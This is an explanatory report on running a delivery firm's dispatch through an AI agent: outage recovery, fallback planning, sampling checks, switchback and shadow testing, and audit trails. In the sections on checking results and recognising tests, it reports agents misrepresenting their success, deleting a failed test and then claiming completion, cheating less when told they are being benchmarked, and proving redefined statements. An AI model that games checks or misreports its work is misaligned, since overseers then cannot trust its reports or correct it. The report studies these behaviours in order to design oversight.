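Restarting the computers did not restore Delta's schedule. On the fourth day the airline had enough crews, but the system that puts a full crew on each flight still needed the most time and manual work to synchronise, according to Delta's *July 2024 operation* (2024). Staff then cut the backlog in the crew-tracking system by 75% in 36 hours, and Delta began 25 July with no cancellations.

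By then Delta had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to the company filing that Board Cybersecurity (2024) reproduces. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend $170 million on costs such as passengers' expenses. It saved $50 million on fuel, which brings the net cost to the $500 million the chief executive had given.

### Starbucks and Blue Yonder, November 2024

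Starbucks had less trouble. On 21 November 2024 Blue Yonder, which supplies software for scheduling staff and running warehouses, was hit by a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment. Starbucks managers in the US and Canada went back to pen and paper, but the stores kept their normal hours, according to *Starbucks is using pens and paper to track pay after vendor hack* (Heinzl, 2024). To pay staff on time, Starbucks paid them for the shifts on that week's schedule, whatever hours they had worked, so someone who had picked up an extra shift might not have been paid for it straight away.

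Starbucks could process payroll again within days, according to ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*. The scheduling platform took longer. Starbucks confirmed on 11 December that the platform was working again, according to TechRepublic's *Starbucks, Supermarkets Targeted in Ransomware Attack*.

Starbucks usually makes its schedules three weeks ahead, which probably helped a great deal. By the day of the attack, most shifts for the next two weeks would already have been scheduled, so managers had time to build the following ones by hand. The distributor's agent replans all day, so its instructions soon go out of date. The distributor could gain some time with little effort by having the agent send every warehouse a full plan each evening for the next day.

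British grocers that used Blue Yonder had mixed results with back-ups. Sainsbury's told Heinzl that its back-up had spared it any disruption. Morrisons switched its warehouses to a back-up system but still expected the availability of some convenience and wholesale products to fall as low as 60%.

### What these cases show about AI agents

All three companies were using conventional software, so their troubles do not show that AI agents stop more often or that firms would recover more slowly when they do. An agent might have helped Southwest by reading thousands of messages from stranded crews and updating the records. But a firm that relies on an agent would still have to repair its plan as well as its computers after an outage. Southwest and Delta had experienced schedulers to do this, whereas the distributor bought its agent partly so that it would not need such people.

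AI suppliers have since withdrawn models at short notice. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, after the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies that had built Fable 5 into their own systems could face interruptions, and advised them to check which of their tools called it.

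The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 came back on 1 July. It had been unavailable for 19 days, and RANE (2026) reported that some routine tasks would now fall back to the older Opus 4.8.

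A coordinating agent that could run only on Fable 5 would have been down for all 19 days. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a firm whose harness could switch between models might have lost an hour or two, plus the time to check that the agent still planned sensibly. No firm seems to have described its experience in nearly as much detail as Southwest and Delta did.

### Recovering step by step

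Suppose the distributor's agent stops at 10 a.m. on a weekday with most of the vans on the road. Staff first have to find out where everything is, so each warehouse counts its stock and each driver reports their position, load and hours left. The reports should describe the same moment. If warehouse 4 counts six pallets at 10:05 and then sends them to warehouse 7, which counts them at 10:40, the same pallets appear twice. Staff also need to know which of the agent's last instructions reached anyone, because the records may show a transfer that no driver received.

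They then need a list of what each delivery depends on. For example, the hospital round needs the refrigerated van and a certified driver, and the island order has to catch a ferry. If the firm has kept its own record of these dependencies, someone can print the list. Otherwise people have to rebuild it from memory, and they will find some of the gaps only when a delivery fails, for instance because a van arrives at a locked gate.

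Twelve people who each make one assignment a minute would make 5,760 in eight hours, or 29% of the agent's 20,000. So a manager has to set priorities and drop some of the work, as Southwest did. Hospital supplies and frozen food might go today and garden furniture tomorrow. Stopping all transfers between warehouses would also help, because each warehouse could then plan without waiting for the others.

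Telling the drivers takes time too. At three minutes a call, 12 people need 100 minutes to ring 400 drivers. A group message is quicker, but a dispatcher still has to know who has read it. Every instruction should show when it was issued, so a driver who receives two can tell which is newer. These steps overlap, since drivers will ring in for instructions while the warehouses are still counting.

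When the agent comes back online, its records are still as they were at ten o'clock. If staff let it resume work straight away, it may send vans to collect pallets that left at noon. Staff should first enter by hand what happened during the outage and check a sample of the records against the shelves. The agent can then produce a plan without sending it. If the plan looks sensible, staff can hand back one warehouse at a time.

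### How people lose the ability to take over

Taking the work back gets harder the longer the agent works well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants where designers had automated the ordinary work and left people to deal with emergencies. Those people get little practice, yet they need unusual skill because they step in only when something has gone wrong. They also know less about the plant's current state than an operator who has been running it for hours. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to take over.

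Some abilities fade faster than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues watched 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. They had more trouble with mental work, which makes up almost all of a dispatcher's job. For example, they found it harder to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display and to decide which navigational step came next.

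Relying on AI may make people worse at doing the work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so different patients or busier doctors may explain part of the fall. But these doctors were still doing every examination themselves, and people who have handed over a whole function may lose more skill.

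An organisation can also lose the people who had the skill. *The three-year test* (Shabad, 2026) describes experts who move from doing the analysis to reviewing the system's recommendations, and then retire after newcomers have learned only to use the tool. Shabad gives no measurements, but ordinary staff turnover is enough to cause trouble. If the distributor keeps 12 former dispatchers and a fifth of them leave each year, about six remain after three years. None of the six will have planned a day's deliveries in that time unless the distributor has made them practise.

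### When the supplier changes something

A supplier can force a firm to recheck its agent, or do without it, even when nothing has broken. Software often calls a model by an alias, a general name that the supplier can switch to a newer version, whereas a pinned name always refers to the same version. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) explains the difference to website operators, whose plug-ins may break when an alias switches versions. At the distributor, such a switch might change the routes without producing an error message.

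Pinning a model version works only until the supplier retires it. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists shutdowns of GPT-5 and o3, a deadline for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a price change for Gemini 4, all within 12 days. These dates fall in the weeks before Christmas, when few distributors would choose to change their dispatch system.

Sometimes a commercial decision between two other companies causes the disruption. In August 2026 OpenAI planned to stop supplying models directly to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, on a proposed date of 12 November. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that Cursor's users could still connect their own OpenAI accounts, but would lose some features that relied on Cursor's connection.

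These changes do more harm when leaving is expensive. Suppose the distributor pays $400,000 a year for its agent and a rival supplier charges the same. Moving would cost $600,000, mostly for rewriting instructions, rebuilding the agent's notes on customers, and testing. Over three years, the current supplier could raise its price by almost $200,000 a year before moving became cheaper. If the distributor keeps the instructions, notes and tests in its own files, moving costs less and the current supplier has less room to raise its price.

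A second supplier gives some protection, though less than it appears to. On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all developed faults within about an hour and a half. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called single outages common but a triple one unusual. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the companies had identified no common cause. Suppose two suppliers are each down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cause that takes both down at once, that overlap rises to about four and a half hours.

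A second route to the same model is cheaper. TechRound reported that, during one Claude outage in 2026, Anthropic said customers who reached the model through Google's or Amazon's cloud services had no trouble. A second route would not have helped in June, when Anthropic disabled two models for everyone.

When many firms depend on one supplier, their fallbacks can fail together too. The distributor might plan to hire outside hauliers if its agent stops. But if the hauliers and the distributor's competitors use the same model, an outage will disrupt them all at once, and they will all want the few vans that a person can still dispatch.

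A firm is not necessarily safer running everything itself. Southwest developed its aircraft program in-house, and a large supplier can afford more engineers than a distributor can. The supplier's service may also improve. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the median number of daily user reports of ChatGPT problems fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, although many more people were using it. But reports about Claude rose sharply in early 2026 as its use grew.

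### What a fallback needs

The law requires some regulated firms to have a plan for leaving a supplier, but any firm that delegates coordination needs a plan that its own staff can carry out.

| Part of the fallback | At the distributor | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Current data outside the agent | A copy of orders, stock, shifts and phone numbers every 15 minutes | The copy needs the same login or network as the agent |
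| Trained people | Two people at each warehouse who can plan a day | They leave, or are on holiday |
| Practice | One warehouse a month runs by hand for a day | Managers pick a quiet day and prepare for it |
| A simpler planner | Ordinary software with usual routes and written rules | Nobody updates the rules when customers change |

The simpler planner does not have to be very good. It could give each driver a familiar area, put hospitals first and reject any shift that breaks the legal limit on hours. Its routes would waste fuel, but people would have a few hundred exceptions to settle instead of 20,000 assignments to make. It should run without any AI model, because a planner that relies on one may stop when the agent does.

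Suppose the fallback costs $270,000 a year, including the overtime and late deliveries on practice days, and the agent saves the distributor $2 million a year. The fallback then takes 13.5% of the saving. If a five-day stoppage would cost $1.25 million without the fallback and $350,000 with it, the fallback saves $900,000 per stoppage, so it pays for itself only if such stoppages happen more than once every 3.3 years.

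A distributor that expects one stoppage a decade would spend $2.7 million to avoid a loss of $900,000. The spending might still be justified if a long stoppage would leave clinics without medicines or drive away its largest customer. Otherwise, the distributor could keep just the data copy and the evening plan, which cost little.

### How long the distributor can wait

A firm's maximum tolerable outage is the longest it can go without a function before the harm becomes unacceptable. For a distributor, the limit depends on the goods. If a hospital holds six hours' worth of a supply and the delivery round takes two hours, the distributor has four hours to send out the van. Frozen food might allow eight hours, and garden furniture two days.

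The distributor can test whether it meets the four-hour limit by switching the agent off and timing its staff. The figures below are invented.

| Step | First rehearsal | Second rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure and decide to take over | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Establish where everything is | 90 minutes | 30 minutes |
| List the dependencies | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Set priorities | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
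| Instruct the drivers | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Total | 5 hours | 2 hours 55 minutes |

The first rehearsal runs an hour over the limit. Before the second, the distributor sets up the data copy, lists its dependencies and lets the duty manager declare a failure without ringing head office. Ringing the hospital drivers first would save even more time. Reconciling the records does not count towards the limit, because staff can do it after the van has left.

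A test means little if everyone knew the date in advance, so it should come without warning and use whoever is on shift. At least one test should have all 12 warehouses running by hand at the same time, perhaps on a quiet Sunday. When only one does, the agent can plan the other 11 around it and hide that warehouse's mistakes.

The distributor also has to know how long its staff could carry on. People who can get the hospital van out within three hours may cope for a day or two at 29% of normal output, but Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. To last that long, the distributor would need a second model already tried on its own routes, or a simpler planner good enough to run most of the business.

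## What a firm can learn by testing the system and checking its results

A rehearsal shows what the distributor's staff can do without the agent. The distributor still has to find out how well the agent does the work. Sometimes this is easy even when nobody can follow an agent's reasoning, because anyone can check the finished result.

### When the result is enough

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a simplified version of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. By Anthropic's count, the Lean proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

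Nobody has to read those lines to trust the proof. Lean accepts or rejects each step regardless of who wrote it or why. Anthropic also confirmed that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A comparison program then confirmed that the agents had proved Fermat's theorem as Lean's main library states it. This check is important because agents can write a valid proof of the wrong statement, as DeepMind's agents did when they redefined the symbols in a theorem.

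The agents also had to coordinate, and their early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded on a platform that kept a shared graph of which statements depended on which. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run without that platform or a researcher's direction. One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a shared database to claim tasks and a grader that checked each submitted proof. They had a head start because Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project.

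The grader checked the mathematics but not the coordination, so the proof would have been just as valid if 300 helpers had sat idle or repeated one another's work. A valid proof may also add nothing to anyone's understanding. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician who holds a five-year grant for the same task says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. That is acceptable for a firm that only needs a correct answer.

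### Why a delivery plan is harder to check

A firm can check parts of a delivery plan in the same way. Software can test every assignment against the drivers' certificates and the legal limits on their hours. If the problem is small enough, someone can prove that a plan is the best possible.

The plan for Asha, Ben and Carla took 150 minutes. Their fastest routes take 40, 50 and 40 minutes, which add up to 130. One of them has to drive to the coast, which adds at least 20 minutes to that person's fastest route, so no plan can take less than 150 minutes. Optimisation software can produce similar proofs for much larger problems, and a manager could accept such a proof without knowing how the agent found its plan.

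But the proof depends on the table of driving times, which may be wrong. The distributor sees only the results of the plan it used. The table gives Ben 90 minutes for the coast, for example, but on a day when Asha drives there, nobody learns how long Ben would have taken.

### How many decisions to check

Mistakes in individual decisions are easier to find, because a person can check a sample. Suppose the agent makes a certain mistake in a share q of its decisions. One random check misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one mistake is therefore:

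1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, and how long they take at thirty seconds each. Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives nearly the same number of checks.

| Share of decisions with the fault | Faults per day at the distributor | Checks needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 149 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 | 25 hours |
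| 0.01% | 2 | 29,956 | 250 hours |

A fault rate of 2% is realistic for some agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. The rate may be different for delivery assignments, which are much shorter than coding sessions, but the distributor could catch a fault that affects 2% of assignments in one morning.

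If 3,000 checks find no instance of a fault, the distributor can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 0.1% of decisions, which still allows up to 20 faults a day. Whether this is acceptable depends on the fault, since 20 slightly long routes cost little but 20 missed medical deliveries could be a disaster.

The formula also assumes that the person checking recognises every fault they encounter. Someone who spots only half the faults needs about 6,000 checks. Reading the agent's summary is a poor substitute for checking the work itself. In one of Zhang's cases, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete.

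Finding faults in how assignments fit together, such as the missing certified driver at warehouse 7, requires a different sample, in which each check covers one warehouse's whole plan for a day. The distributor produces only 12 of these plans a day, so staff would need about 250 days to check 2,995, even if they examined every plan.

### Faults that arrive together

Random sampling works best when faults are scattered evenly, but an agent's faults often share a cause. Suppose the agent misreads the calendar on one day in a hundred and then gets 10% of that day's assignments wrong. The average fault rate is 0.1%, so 3,000 checks should be enough to find a fault if the faults were scattered evenly. Because they all fall on a few days, the chance of finding one depends heavily on how the distributor spreads the checks across days.

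| How the distributor spreads 3,000 checks | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| All on one day | 1% |
| 300 a day for 10 days | 10% |
| 100 a day for 30 days | 26% |
| 10 a day for 300 days | 86% |

A few checks every day are therefore much more useful than an intensive audit once a year. But the supplier may change the model before the distributor finishes checking it. If an update arrives every 60 days, ten checks a day give only a 32% chance of finding the calendar fault in any one version. Results from earlier versions are still some evidence about the new one, though nobody can say how much.

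However much the distributor samples in ordinary weeks, it will not see how the agent handles a strike or a flood. It could wait years for one, or it could simulate the conditions and test the agent.

### Why two systems cannot share the same vans

Even if a firm finds few faults in the agent's work, the agent may not be better than the dispatchers it replaced. To compare them, the firm can let the agent plan a randomly chosen half of the routes and have a dispatcher plan the rest. This is an A/B test, which technology companies use to compare two versions of a web page.

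The test can mislead when both halves draw on the same resources. Suppose a warehouse has twenty routes, ten new vans and ten old ones that take half an hour longer each day. The agent plans its ten routes first and takes all the new vans. Its drivers finish half an hour earlier than the dispatcher's, so the agent appears to save time. If it planned all twenty routes, it would use the old vans too, and the saving would disappear.

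Statisticians call this interference, because the treatment of one unit affects the results of another. An online marketplace wants to know how a change would affect total sales if it applied to the whole market, but *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) explains that randomising individual customers gives a biased estimate of that effect. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) confirmed the bias in an experiment on Airbnb's fees. In another experiment, on the prices Airbnb suggests to hosts, interference accounted for an estimated 54% of the apparent effect. That estimate was not statistically significant, because the experiment could reliably detect only extremely severe bias.

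Matching people to jobs also limits how the distributor can combine two plans. Suppose a second plan sends Asha to the city and Ben to the coast, while Carla keeps the hospital route. If the distributor took Asha's route from the second plan and Ben's from the first, both would go to the city, so it has to switch them together. Carla's route is the same in both plans, so it doesn't help the distributor judge which is better.

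*Experimental Design for Matching* (Wang, 2026) shows that if a firm tosses a coin to choose between two whole plans, its estimate is right on average but generally does not become more precise as the number of people grows. A test with 400 drivers may be no more informative than one with four, because the firm has still tossed only one coin. Wang's alternative divides the differences between the two plans into separate chains and loops, like the swap between Asha and Ben, and makes random choices along each. This gives the firm more information from one comparison, but it can leave some people unmatched, which is a problem when every route needs a driver.

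### Switching the whole system back and forth

Many firms avoid these problems by running a switchback experiment, which means randomly choosing which of the two systems the whole operation will use in each period. Researchers used a similar method in the 1930s, when they alternated the diets of dairy cows to compare milk yields, because testing both diets on the same cow was fairer than comparing two different cows.

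*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes how ride-hailing companies use this method. A company testing a new pricing algorithm treats an entire city as one unit, so drivers on the old prices never compete with drivers on the new ones. It might alternate between the old and new pricing every hour or two for a couple of weeks. In earlier work, Bojinov and a co-author also used switchbacks to compare how well algorithms and people carry out large financial trades, which is close to comparing an agent with a dispatcher.

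The main difficulty is carry-over, meaning that each system's decisions affect how well the other performs after a switch. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, give the example of a simple rule that always sends the nearest driver and a more careful system that keeps drivers where the next jobs will probably arise. When the simple rule takes over, it does unusually well for a while because the careful system has left the drivers well placed. The careful system then does unusually badly when it returns, because the drivers are out of position. An experiment that ignores this can severely underestimate the benefit of the careful system.

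Hu and Wager's remedy is to discard the results from just after each switch. They tested it in a simulation based on New York taxi journeys, comparing two rules for sharing rides over 100 periods of 4,000 seconds each, a little over an hour. Discarding the first 800 seconds of each period reduced the average error in estimated profit from 2.64 to 0.56. Ranges meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so 92% of the time, up from 78%.

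Carry-over would last much longer at the distributor. A taxi is free again within the hour, but pallets that the agent moves to warehouse 9 on Monday may still be there on Friday. The distributor might have to switch weekly and discard the first two days of each week's data, which would leave only 26 periods in half a year. If the share of on-time deliveries normally varies by about 2 percentage points from week to week, the comparison's margin of error would be about 1.6 points either way. The distributor could detect a large improvement but would probably miss a small one.

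Recording more deliveries each week would improve precision less than it seems, because precision depends largely on the number of independent assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that switchbacks can produce a great many observations from relatively few independent assignments. Dividing the country into regions and switching each separately would give more assignments, but they would be independent only if the regions had little effect on one another. The distributor's agent spends much of its time moving stock between regions, so that condition probably doesn't hold.

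*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists conditions that may make the method unsuitable, including large carry-over effects, complex interactions between regions, high switching costs and rapid change. The distributor faces all four to at least some degree. It might still run the experiment, because a rough comparison of whole systems is better than a precise comparison of routes that interfere with one another. The result would apply to the season of the test, and Hu and Wager warn that a firm can infer little about July from a December experiment without further assumptions.

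### Running the agent in the shadows

The distributor can learn a lot before the agent controls anything. In shadow running, the agent receives live orders and stock figures and produces a plan, but the harness stores the plan instead of sending it out. The dispatchers continue to make and use their own plan. Each evening someone compares the two plans, looks for broken rules and asks about the largest differences.

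Some differences will expose gaps in the agent's data. If the dispatcher kept a van back for the late ferry and the agent did not, the distributor has found a dependency to write down. Others will be improvements that no dispatcher had considered. The distributor can also run a new version of the model alongside the current one without acting on its plans, which is much safer than discovering how it differs once it is directing vans.

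Shadow running cannot show how the agent's own plan would have turned out. By ten o'clock the agent may be planning around a van that it assigned to warehouse 9 but the dispatcher sent elsewhere. The firm has to keep resetting the agent to the real positions, so it tests many short stretches of planning but never the effects of the agent's decisions over a whole week. The test would therefore miss a feedback loop like the one with the bottled water.

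The distributor should also compare the agent with something simpler than a dispatcher, such as its fallback planner, whose written rules are easy to inspect. If 93% of orders arrive on time under the planner and 94% under the agent, a gain of one percentage point has to justify the agent's fee, the checks it needs and its obscurity. That could be enough for a large distributor, but a comparison with a badly run dispatch desk would have overstated the agent's benefit.

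### Planting problems on purpose

Shadow running tests the agent only on problems that happen to occur that week. To see how the agent handles rare problems, the distributor has to plant them. It could give a copy of the agent a message that a lorry is "delayed to 12", a stock count from yesterday, or a certificate that expires at noon.

Paduraru and colleagues propose a systematic way to test an agent. The firm first writes rules that software can check against the trace, such as a rule that the agent must verify an instruction before acting on it. A program then makes small, realistic changes to the inputs, searching within a fixed budget for combinations that make the agent break a rule. It also simulates faults in the services around the agent, such as missing replies and out-of-date data. When it finds a failure, it stores the steps so that engineers can replay them, and the firm can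 repeat the same test after every update.

If the agent passes 50 planted cases, the distributor can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 6% of similar cases. That estimate doesn't cover kinds of problem that nobody thought to plant. The distributor should also test the whole system. Anthropic has warned that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results overall, which testing one agent at a time would miss.

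Planted faults can also test the people who check the agent. Suppose the distributor hides 50 faults among ordinary assignments, and its checkers find 40 of them and 12 real ones. The checkers seem to catch four faults in five, so there were probably about 15 real faults, of which they missed about three. The number missed will be higher if planted faults are easier to spot than real ones, as they often are.

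### When the agent recognises the test

A test is less useful if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) examined this with a task that gave the model an opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

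The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. When automatic graders marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, peralice first assumed from the model's account that the graders were faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, which is a concern for anyone who checks agents by reading their explanations.

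The distributor can make planted cases harder to recognise by copying the wording, timing and clutter of real messages. Shadow running helps because the orders are real, though an agent might notice that none of its instructions take effect. Sampling the agent's live decisions avoids most of the risk that it recognises a test. A firm should therefore be suspicious if the agent does much better on planted cases than on similar live ones.

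### Checks without a threat

Checks on people do more than find mistakes, because people who know about them may behave better. Suppose a haulier could send the distributor a false bill for $200. The haulier has no financial reason to cheat if:

p × F > g

Here p is the chance that an audit catches the false bill, F is everything the haulier would then lose, and g is the gain from cheating. If the distributor audits one bill in 20 and always recognises a false one, a loss of more than $4,000 is enough to discourage false billing on every delivery.

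An AI agent pays no fine and loses no income, so F is zero and more audits do not deter it. Fable 5.2 responded to the benchmark sentence in its prompt a little as if it were deterred, but nothing suggests that its behaviour would change with the real chance of an audit. A firm could add such a sentence to every prompt, but the next model may not respond the same way.

If checks don't deter faults, each check mainly protects the decision it covers, so whether it pays for itself depends on what the fault would cost. A thirty-second check by someone who earns $30 an hour costs 25 cents. Suppose one assignment in 1,000 has a fault that would cost $400. Checking before the van leaves then saves an average of 40 cents per assignment, and the distributor should check every assignment. If the fault would cost $100, the average saving is only 10 cents, and checking every assignment loses money.

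Samples are still useful because they can lead to repairs. If a sample exposes the misread calendar, engineers can fix the error once for all 12 warehouses, whereas a warning to one dishonest haulier may not change how the others behave. The distributor can also have software block forbidden actions, which works whether or not the agent can be penalised.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest restoring penalties by applying them to the agent's owner. Before starting a task, the agent would deposit money with a neutral holder. The client would have a fixed period to challenge the result, and a panel of people or AI agents would settle any dispute and could order the agent to forfeit the deposit. Each agent would also build up a record that affected its future work. These penalties fall on the company that owns the money and wants the work. It can retrain or replace a careless agent, so F is no longer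 zero for someone who can act on it. But the penalties are only as effective as the checks, because a client cannot challenge a fault it does not notice.

### Giving the agent only as much authority as the firm can check

Tomašev and colleagues build these ideas into a broader framework, which starts from a rule they call contract-first decomposition. Before delegating a task, the firm has to decide how it will verify the result. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the firm divides the task into smaller pieces until it can verify each one. Anthropic's 1,000 agents worked nearly this way. They could organise themselves almost as they liked because a grader could check each of their 60 statements.

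An agent's authority then depends on its record and on the stakes. A new agent might have a spending limit and a compulsory reviewer, while one with a long, good record works with little interference. Routine, easily reversed actions need only a standing permission, but critical ones need a separate permission for each task and sometimes a person's approval. Under the framework, an agent whose record worsens sharply loses its permissions at once.

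Applied to the distributor, this might produce the following limits.

| Decision | What the firm can verify | Can anyone undo it? | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping next week's shifts | Hours and certificates, immediately | Yes, until the shift starts | Acts alone |
| Moving pallets between warehouses | Stock levels, within a day | Yes, for the price of a return trip | Acts alone up to ten pallets |
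| Sending away a warehouse's only refrigerated van | The effect on deliveries, that afternoon | Not once it has left | Needs a person's approval |
| Changing which customers come first | The effect on customers, after months if at all | Not if they have left | May only make suggestions |

An agent's record is easy to inflate. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could earn a good reputation by accepting only simple tasks, so a firm should not give an agent control of the refrigerated vans because it has handled a thousand shift swaps successfully. A record can also mislead after the agent moves to a new model version, because the previous version did some of the recorded work.

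The framework requires negotiation, verification and record-keeping, which can take more time and computing power than a short, low-risk task is worth. Tomašev and colleagues would let such tasks skip the procedure. They also recognise that people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them, so a firm that asks for approval everywhere may end up with less real oversight than one that asks rarely. They propose the framework but report no trial of it.

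The distributor would also lose some of the flexibility it paid for. Suppose it lets the agent change one driver's route at a time and requires approval for anything larger, because people can check a single change quickly. At seven in the morning the agent learns that Carla's certificate has expired. The best remedy is to send Asha to the hospital and Carla to the coast, but that changes two routes at once, so the hospital's delivery is delayed until a manager answers the phone and approves the swap.

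Dividing the work into smaller pieces can make this worse. Dividing a proof works because the pieces fit together by logic, and Lean checks the connections between them too. Nobody knows how to verify the connections between the pieces of a delivery plan. The distributor could replace its agent with 12 separate planners, one for each warehouse, and check each plan far more easily, but then nobody would decide which warehouse gets the last 40 pallets.

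## What records and independent reviewers can establish

One morning, the distributor's agent proposes sending warehouse 7's only refrigerated van to warehouse 9. The duty manager approves the move and the van leaves. That afternoon, a hospital calls to ask where its delivery is. To find out what went wrong, the distributor has to rely on the records the harness stored that morning and on whoever it asks to examine them.

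### What a trace has to hold

A log entry reading "van moved, approved" would be of little use to a reviewer. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) used 24 sources to list the minimum a firm should record whenever an agent changes something in the outside world. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) would also give auditors the model and harness versions. The table combines these requirements.

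| What to store | For the van | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The agent's account and its permission to move vans | Nobody can tell a permitted move from one that the software failed to block |
| Versions | The model, harness and rules in force at 9:10 | An investigator tests the wrong model or applies a later rule |
| Inputs | Orders, vans and certificates as they stood at 9:10 | The investigator judges a morning decision with afternoon data |
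| Exact action | The van, its destination and its departure time | The firm knows what someone asked for but not what the agent did |
| Approval | Who approved the move, when, and under which rule | Nobody can say who accepted the risk |
| Effect | The number of the message to the driver's phone | The instruction may never have reached anyone |
| Links | A shared reference number on all these records | Someone has to match them up by guesswork |

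Koch and Wellbrock describe a purchasing agent that pauses for approval, as it should, but stores the approval without the approver's identity or the data behind the decision. The purchase may have been proper, but the firm cannot show that it was. The distributor should also store what the manager's screen displayed. If it read "Move van to warehouse 9?", she could not have known from it that this was the last refrigerated van.

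Paduraru and colleagues would link each statement in a trace to its source. An investigator could then follow a statement such as "warehouse 7 has no frozen orders this morning" back to the query that produced it, and see whether the query failed or the agent misread the result.

### What each record proves

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out what different kinds of record can support, and the table gives some examples. A trace can be wrong even if it contains every item in the table.

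| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a stored file | Nobody has changed the file since someone computed the hash | Whether the contents were true |
| Outside timestamp | The record existed by that time | When the event itself happened |
| Signature | Someone used a particular person's or agent's key | Whether the owner of the key used it, and what they intended |
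| Recorded approval | The firm recorded a decision to approve | Whether the approver understood the consequences |
| Log entry | The event passed through the logging software | Whether other events bypassed it |
| Finding by an auditing agent | The agent compared certain records with a policy | Whether it interpreted the policy correctly |

These methods are stronger together. If each record contains the hash of the one before it, changing an old record breaks the chain from that point on. The distributor could also lodge the latest hash with an outside timestamping service every night. Anyone who rewrote Tuesday's records on Thursday would then produce a hash that did not match the one lodged on Tuesday night. These checks cannot detect a record that was false when the software wrote it, because its hash would still be valid.

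Missing records are a separate problem. Brömme proposes a simple measure of coverage:

C = M / N

N is the number of events the distributor expected to find in the records, and M is the number it found. Suppose the service that delivers messages to drivers' phones counted 20,000 assignments on Tuesday and the trace contains 19,940. Coverage (M/N) is 99.7%, and someone should look for the other 60. The distributor needs to get N from a source other than the trace, because otherwise coverage would be 100% however many records were missing. Even a true 100% would not show whether a warehouse manager had rung a driver directly.

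### Why the van left

If the records of the van's move are complete and accurate, the distributor knows what happened. The records show that the agent had permission, that the manager approved, and that the hospital's order reached the system at 9:20, ten minutes after the decision.

The organisation knows less about why the agent made its choice. The trace includes the agent's stated reason, that warehouse 9 had twelve frozen orders waiting and warehouse 7 had none, but as with any written reasoning, that may not be what produced the choice.

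Reviewers also can't tell from the trace alone whether the move was a mistake. It looks sensible given the data the agent received, but the hospital has ordered every Tuesday this year, and a dispatcher who remembered that would have kept the van. The trace contains no plan in which the van stayed, so someone who knows the hospital has to supply that alternative for comparison.

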